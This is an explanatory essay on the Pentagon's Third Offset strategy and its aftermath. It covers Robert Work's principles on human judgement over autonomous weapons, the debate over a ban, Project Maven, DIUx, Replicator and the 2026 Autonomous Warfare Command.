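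Patrick Murphy, the Army's second-ranking civilian, replied that American soldiers protect people and that the Army would not compromise on this. He was giving a reason to accept a disadvantage, without showing that the Army would avoid one. General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training and doctrine, had a better answer. He said an artillery shell is already autonomous once it leaves the gun, because nobody can call it back if a school bus drives into its path. Soldiers therefore judge the risk before they fire, by studying where civilians are likely to be and how often the weapon misses. If they did the same for autonomous weapons, their judgement would not slow the weapon down afterwards. The comparison is limited, though, because a shell goes where the gunner aimed it and does not look for a target when it gets there.

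So the delay a human decision causes depends on when somebody makes it. An officer who gives a missile five targets before launch loses no time in the fight, but a tank crew deciding under fire may lose a few seconds, long enough for the enemy to shoot again. Kendall's tank also falls between Work's rule and his exception, because it is defending itself at machine speed and it is aiming at people.

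Work seems to have treated the rule as a policy rather than a moral principle. In the 2017 talk he could envision a weapon with general AI, which would match human intelligence in every respect, making its own decisions to kill. He said the Pentagon did not want to pursue this "at this time". He defended human control mainly by arguing that people and machines fight better together, and that testers must be able to confirm that a machine does what they expect. Both reasons could stop holding as machines improve. By 2019 he was asking of war at machine speed, "at what point is the human an impediment?" (quoted in Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield*, 2019). He would have had no need to ask this if he believed it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill.

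### The seven principles of 2021

In April 2021 Work proposed seven principles for the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in combat. In shortened form, they are:

1. A responsible chain of human command must guide and oversee every use of such weapons, and set the objectives, rules of engagement and limits.
2. Only people may decide to begin a sequence of actions that could kill someone. This includes the decision to activate a weapon that will then select its own targets.
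3. People can never transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. That includes how the weapon performs, what the target is and whether civilians are nearby.
5. Once a person has begun the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further human oversight, within authorised limits of law, ethics, space and time.
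6. The weapon's selection of a target meets the standard of appropriate human judgement if it belongs to a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Control in or on the loop is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected or is breaking the law, and somebody must investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants.

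In 2017 Work said that American weapons would not decide what target to hit. These principles allow them to do so once a commander has launched a lawful attack. A person still decides when to use lethal force, so the principles are consistent with the wording of December 2015, but not with the promise that there would always be a man in the loop.

The principle on responsibility rests on the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions. Work argued that these duties bind people and that a weapon cannot make a legal determination, so a commander could never escape blame by pointing to the machine.

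This settles who must answer for an attack, but not whether that person could have foreseen what the weapon would do. Work tried to address this by requiring commanders to understand the weapon beforehand. That is feasible for a torpedo that homes in on a submarine's noise, but much harder for a learning machine, because even its makers may struggle to explain its decisions, as Breaking Defense noted in its report on the 2017 conference. Work wrote that humans must also take responsibility for the uncertainty when an outcome is uncertain, but a commander who accepts an unknown risk to civilians has not shown that taking it was lawful.

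Work used the skeets to argue against requiring human supervision. They attack within seconds of release, so keeping a human in the loop would take 40 operators, each watching one skeet. He thought such a requirement might even push commanders back to unguided weapons, which would kill more bystanders.

This is convincing for a weapon that covers a few acres for a few seconds, but less so for one that hunts over a wide area. Work described one such weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers, attacking anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high. A data link could have let the weapon ask a person before attacking, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness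 to exploit. Work cited the cancellation as proof of American caution, but it also suggests that this kind of weapon needed a person supervising it.

### The case for a ban

By then Work was also vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In November 2019 the panel urged the armed forces not to let debates over ethics and human control "paralyze AI development", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In its draft final report of January 2021, the panel advised the United States not to agree to a ban on autonomous weapons.

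*U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) covered the public discussion of that draft for Reuters. Work said he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, reducing deaths from misidentified targets. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said.

In the paper that April, he cited evidence from an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan. Misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those errors. He also cited the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Work blamed the shootdown on commanders overloaded by threats from several directions.

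These cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but they don't show that machines would make fewer, so "hypothesis" was the right word for that claim. In 2016 Kendall had cited an image-analysis program that mistook a baby holding a toothbrush for a boy with a baseball bat. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but in war the enemy will also try to fool the program. The cases also support a more modest remedy than autonomous weapons. For the Vincennes, Work himself suggested software to combine and process the data for its commanders, who would still have decided whether to fire.

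Campaigners for a ban argue that only a person can judge whether an attack is proportionate, and that someone must be to blame for a war crime. About 30 countries supported a ban by early 2021. Stephen Hawking and other scientists had warned of an arms race and of such weapons reaching extremists. *Meaningful human command* (2023) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants autonomous weapons to be supervised by people who can intervene and switch them off in time, and wants a ban on those that select and attack people. Work had used the phrase "moral imperative" in favor of such weapons, but Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* suggested that the moral imperative may be to exclude weapons that target humans directly, because software has no moral agency.

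Work's third principle was his answer to the question of who is to blame. The commission opposed a treaty, arguing that it would harm American interests and be hard to enforce. In its final report that March, it predicted that any commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). The enforcement objection is strong, since a software change could make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous and inspectors might never notice. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, replied that dwelling on Chinese and Russian investment "only serves to encourage arms races". A commissioner from Microsoft also worried that pressure to build machines that react quickly could escalate conflicts.

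Work also argued from experience, writing that American forces had safely used weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades, beginning with a homing torpedo first used against German U-boats in May 1943. But most of that record comes from semi-autonomous weapons. He described two autonomous weapons designed to go out and search an area; one never saw combat and the other never entered service. Another autonomous weapon, a mine called CAPTOR, released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It was safe largely because there are no civilians in deep water.

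The weapons in his history attack ships, submarines, vehicles, missile launchers, aircraft and missiles, and none picks out individual people. A ban limited to weapons that target people would not cover them, and in Brussels Work had rejected a machine that chooses a person to shoot. He did not include that limit in his seven principles. The Red Cross's demand for supervision is a bigger obstacle to agreement, because Work called a blanket requirement of that kind "neither realistic nor desirable".

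### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023 and kept the requirement for appropriate human judgement. Three years later, "appropriate human judgement" still lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department has become more ambitious about using autonomous weapons, and in October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

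People also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) calls a weapon with a human on the loop semi-autonomous, but by the Pentagon's definition a Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous, because the machine selects the targets even though a person can stop it. The entry also treats the difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons as one of degree, because people monitor and react so much more slowly than machines. A supervisor with only two seconds to object may have no real chance to stop the weapon.

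The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to give human judgement a more definite meaning in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it completed on 10 June 2026. The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also write the directive's review process into law and require each system to:

- allow human operators to supervise it and to intervene or shut it down
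- have fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of how it selected its targets

The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its independent testing office would check that the weapons work against opponents who adapt, although the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

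The draft is stricter on supervision than Work was in 2021. He wanted human control in or on the loop to be optional. A skeet that attacks within seconds of release would have trouble meeting a requirement that an operator be able to stop it. Whether it complied would depend largely on whether the law applied to each munition or to the attack as a whole.

The committee's text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The text would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Work's commission had also wanted to reserve that decision for people. The text leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

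## What did the Pentagon do with the idea?

The Pentagon turned the Third Offset into a set of committees, small offices and trial projects. The committees had stopped meeting by the end of 2018, but two of the offices and an AI project called Maven continued after that. The 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted much of Work's thinking.

### Hagel's launch and Carter's additions

Work had learned from the second offset that a change this large had to come from the top. He first recruited Admiral James Winnefeld, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then made his case to Chuck Hagel in a classified briefing. Kathryn Harris, Hagel's special assistant, told Gentile and colleagues that the briefing led directly to two steps Hagel took on 15 November 2014. Hagel issued a memo that created the Defense Innovation Initiative and put Work in charge of it, and he told a defence forum in California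 that he expected the initiative to grow into a third offset strategy.

Hagel did not name a winning technology in that speech. He said the key to the earlier offsets had been combining new systems with new ways of operating. Gentile and colleagues see a contradiction here that the Third Offset never resolved, because its supporters sometimes meant AI and autonomy in particular and sometimes any innovation that might help. Work came to regret the label, and told Gentile and colleagues that the plainer "Defense Innovation Initiative" might have provoked less resistance.

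Ash Carter replaced Hagel as defense secretary in February 2015. He needed little persuading, since as deputy secretary in 2012 he had set up an office to find quick ways to counter new Chinese weapons. His main addition to the strategy was a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley. He also attended a meeting of Work's main committee, which showed reluctant officials that he took the strategy seriously.

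### The panel and the Breakfast Club

That committee was the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel. According to Small Wars Journal's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025), it looked for technologies and concepts that would sustain American military advantages, and its director was Grant, Work's aide. Work and Winnefeld led the panel with Stephanie O'Sullivan from the intelligence agencies, and General Paul Selva replaced Winnefeld in 2015. Every three months it brought together 15 to 20 people from the armed services, the regional commands and the civilian offices.

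Many people in the Pentagon expected to outlast the Third Offset. They had heard similar promises in the 1990s and 2000s under names such as "Transformation", and in March 2015 Winnefeld told them that stalling would be a mistake. Christine Wormuth, then the Pentagon's policy chief, compared the meetings to being told to eat her vegetables, though she later decided they were important. Selva thought the Islamic State had helped change minds by showing what a poorly equipped force could do with small drones.

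The "Breakfast Club" did the panel's staff work. Its members were mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and civilians of similar rank who could speak directly to their bosses. They met twice a month on Wednesdays at 8:30 a.m., reportedly without breakfast or coffee. They drafted papers, planned the panel's agenda and checked Work's speeches. Ylli Bajraktari, another of Work's aides, estimated that at the start a third of them believed in the Third Offset, a third came because they had been ordered to, and a third were curious sceptics.

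Work also wanted officers to discover the value of new technology for themselves, through war games. In a February 2015 memo he complained that the department's ability to test ideas this way had atrophied. The services had been keeping their results to themselves. Work and Selva moved some of the services' war-gaming money into a central fund. Anyone who wanted a grant had to apply and post preliminary findings in a shared archive.

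Selva called the fund a success in 2017 because the archive was filling up and applications kept coming. Neither fact shows that a game changed what anyone bought. The selectors also gave some preference to games that matched Third Offset priorities. This was a weak way to test what Work called a hypothesis, since a game about how to use AI is unlikely to show that the money should have gone elsewhere.

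The Pentagon's cost and programme analysts had to change their priorities too. Elaine Simmons, their deputy director, recalled that they wanted to commission a study of suicide among service members. Work refused because he wanted the office to concentrate on new capabilities. His refusal partly supports the critics who said that enthusiasts for technology neglected personnel, although a single decision is weak evidence about the whole department.

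### Old weapons and new suppliers

The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Carter had founded in 2012, found new uses for existing weapons. In its best-known project, it adapted the SM-6, a missile that Navy ships used against aircraft, to hit ships as well. It did this because the Navy's anti-ship missile, the Harpoon, had less range than newer Russian and Chinese weapons. The office also worked on swarms of tiny drones and on high-speed projectiles that existing guns could fire at incoming missiles, a cheaper defence than the interceptors Work had worried about in *20YY*.

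The office's budget rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016, and Carter made the office permanent that November. When a Pentagon official tried to move it under DARPA in 2019, Congress refused and placed it under the deputy secretary.

Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), the Silicon Valley outpost, was meant to reach technology firms that sold to a world market and saw little reason to build special products for the Pentagon. Carter proposed the unit in a lecture at Stanford University in April 2015. It drew on the example of In-Q-Tel, the venture capital firm the CIA chartered in 1999, but it offered firms contracts without asking for equity. The unit started poorly, and in May 2016 Carter replaced its director with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity firm, and gave him a budget and more freedom.

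Shah said DIUx took about 60 days on average to go from a request for proposals to a contract. It accepted a project only if some part of the armed forces would help pay for it, which showed that the need was real. Navy SEALs, for example, wanted to protect the first person through the door in a raid. They had hoped for stronger body armour, but that proved impractical, so DIUx sent them to five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The engineers built a small drone that could map a room and locate the people in it. The contract cost $1.5 million, and the SEALs had the technology within a few months.

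Shah accepted that a drone that scans a room will not deter China, and argued that the technology mattered less than proof that the Pentagon could buy quickly from new suppliers. He thought the department would have rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal outright. But buying a $1.5 million drone for a single unit is much easier than replacing a fleet, and DIUx's early successes did not show whether its methods would work at that scale.

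### The money

In his December 2015 speech, Work said that the 2017 budget request would contain $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations. The request put about $18 billion towards the Third Offset over five years, with roughly $3.6 billion of it in 2017. Work's figure therefore makes sense only as a multi-year total, although it sounded like a sum for one year. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the $18 billion also covered the development of weapons and other equipment.

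The Pentagon asked for about $583 billion for 2017, and the Third Offset made up around 0.6 percent of its request. The amount was small partly by choice. Gentile and colleagues describe an administration in its last year that found it easier to win small sums for improving existing systems than funding for major new programmes. Work had also studied how William Perry introduced guided munitions in the 1970s. Perry knew he could not order the Air Force to drop everything else, so he started small and improved the technology until the services accepted it.

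### The services' objection

The armed services had good reason to worry about Work's experiments succeeding, because money for new technology would probably come out of the existing force. That would mean fewer Army brigades, aircraft squadrons and ships. Selva said it was fair to say that Work thought the services cared too much about the size of their forces.

Jim McCarthy, a retired naval officer who worked on the Third Offset for the Navy, defended his service, saying it did not dispute the need to modernise and was already developing long-range missiles, better sensors and uncrewed vessels. But it also had to run its existing fleet and pay for the ships it had ordered, he said, and could redesign that fleet only if it agreed to "stop doing something". Britain's Royal Navy had made such a choice when it went largely without its own aircraft for a period to afford new carriers and F-35s.

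McCarthy's defence shows a gap in Work's approach. The Navy is responsible for today's missions as well as those of the 2030s, and it cannot cancel a patrol just because a better drone may arrive in ten years. Only the secretary, the president and Congress can decide which missions to give up. Work could avoid that argument by running small experiments, but they left the structure of the armed forces mostly unchanged.

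### Project Maven

Work's panel supervised three demonstration projects. One used AI to help analysts search satellite images for signs of North Korean missiles. Another was a centre where the armed forces and intelligence agencies shared information about space operations. It became the National Space Defense Center in 2017. The last, Project Maven, produced the clearest AI result of the Third Offset.

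Work created Maven in a memo dated 26 April 2017, less than three months before he left office. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles and people in the footage, so that analysts could concentrate on what mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. This was human-machine collaboration in Work's sense, because the software sorted the images and people decided what to do about them.

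Google supplied some of the AI. In April 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in "the business of war", and Google later decided not to renew the contract. Gentile and colleagues call this ironic, because the Third Offset depended on commercial firms for its most advanced technology. Work had planned for slow Pentagon contracting and for firms' lack of commercial interest, but a 60-day contract does not address engineers' moral objections.

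Other companies took over the work on Maven after Google left. The project had begun with software for labelling drone video, but it grew into part of the battle network. Palantir, a data analysis firm, built the Maven Smart System, which combines information from many kinds of sensor and helps commanders choose targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to make the system a "program of record", meaning an established programme with its own place in the budget.

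The Pentagon also clashed with AI companies again. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, but a year later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label threatened the company's business with defence contractors, and Anthropic sued.

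Employees objected in 2018, and their company gave up the contract. In 2026 the company itself objected, though it wanted to keep working for the Pentagon on certain conditions. Its condition on weapons was close to Work's 2017 promise that American weapons would not decide which target to hit.

### How the Third Offset ended

James Mattis, who became defence secretary in January 2017, kept Work on for six months and did not object to his ideas. But he told Selva that the Third Offset was not a strategy. He saw it as a way to get new capabilities, from which the department could then build strategies, and he dropped the name.

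Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, was a former Boeing executive who preferred settled routines to disruption. Shanahan chaired the panel only once, for a briefing on Maven. Harris believes the conversations that followed led to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Grant recalled that the panel last met in June or July 2018, and the Breakfast Club ended with it. In August, however, Shanahan made DIUx permanent and dropped "Experimental" from its name, making it the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU).

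By then the department had a new National Defense Strategy, published in January 2018. The strategy named "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism," as the primary concern, called China a strategic competitor, and warned that the American military advantage was eroding. It also listed AI and autonomy among the important technologies and acknowledged that private firms were behind much of the innovation. Work regarded it as essentially the Third Offset. Elbridge Colby, then a senior Pentagon strategy official, said the department could not have had the new strategy without the Third Offset, though he thought it was broader and less focused on technology.

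### RAND's verdict

Gentile and colleagues offer three ways to judge the Third Offset, and they give a verdict on each:

- **Did it offset Chinese and Russian capabilities?** It was too early to say when they finished their research in November 2020, though it had not done so during its short life.
- **Did the 2018 strategy adopt its core principles?** Yes.
- **Did it help the Pentagon to work with Silicon Valley?** Yes.

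The unanswered question mattered most to Work, because he wanted to convince an attacker that an attack would fail. A strategy document can change what the department asks for without changing what an opponent would face. Selva worried that even this success might not last, because a later secretary could write a new strategy and people might forget.

The verdict on the 2018 strategy also depends on how much credit Work deserves for it. Gentile and colleagues concede that they cannot show a direct link and that the shift might have happened anyway. Carter, Winnefeld and O'Sullivan were already moving in the same direction by 2014, and Russia's annexation of Crimea would have made many officials reconsider. The verdict on Silicon Valley fits DIUx well but doesn't fit Google.

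The evidence comes largely from people who took part. The Joint History Office, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, commissioned the study, and two vice chairmen had helped to lead the panel. Wormuth, whose change of mind the study cites as evidence, also directed the RAND programme that produced it. These connections are a reason for caution about the study's claims of influence, since hardly anyone in it had an interest in saying that the Third Offset made no difference. They do not discredit its account of who met whom and when, much of which memos and speeches confirm.

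### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones, mainly with China in mind. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the programme faced immense technological and personnel challenges. A commentary in Defense One (2026) describes it as "limping along" by 2025, without steady funding or a permanent home. The Pentagon dissolved it late that year.

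A new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, took over its work. The group received $225.9 million for 2026, and the Pentagon then asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. The larger sum was uncertain because, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains, only $1 billion of it was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, and the bill's prospects were already poor in April.

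Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further on 30 September 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth wants the new command to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes and speed up buying. He is also creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A planning team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get the command started.

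The clearest documented link to the Third Offset is DIU, which Carter founded in 2015. Its director, Owen West, took leave to run Project Agincourt and is now designing the new command. His team also plans to connect troops directly with entrepreneurs, much as DIUx did.

Other similarities are weaker evidence of Work's influence. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's acting comptroller called "manned-unmanned teaming" the future of combat when he presented the 2027 budget. Work had used almost the same idea a decade earlier, but the Army was pairing helicopters with drones before he made it part of a strategy. Hegseth credited Ukraine, where both sides have shown what large numbers of cheap drones can do. An official who had never heard of Work could have drawn the same lesson from that war.

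The new command would also give autonomous warfare a large organisation of its own, which the Third Offset never did. Work relied on persuading the existing services, and his panel disappeared when his successor lost interest. The new command would be much harder to abandon because it would have a four-star officer and a component in each service (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

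The new autonomous command does not exist yet. Under a memo dated 30 November 2026, which Vincent obtained, the Pentagon must send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up money is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass.
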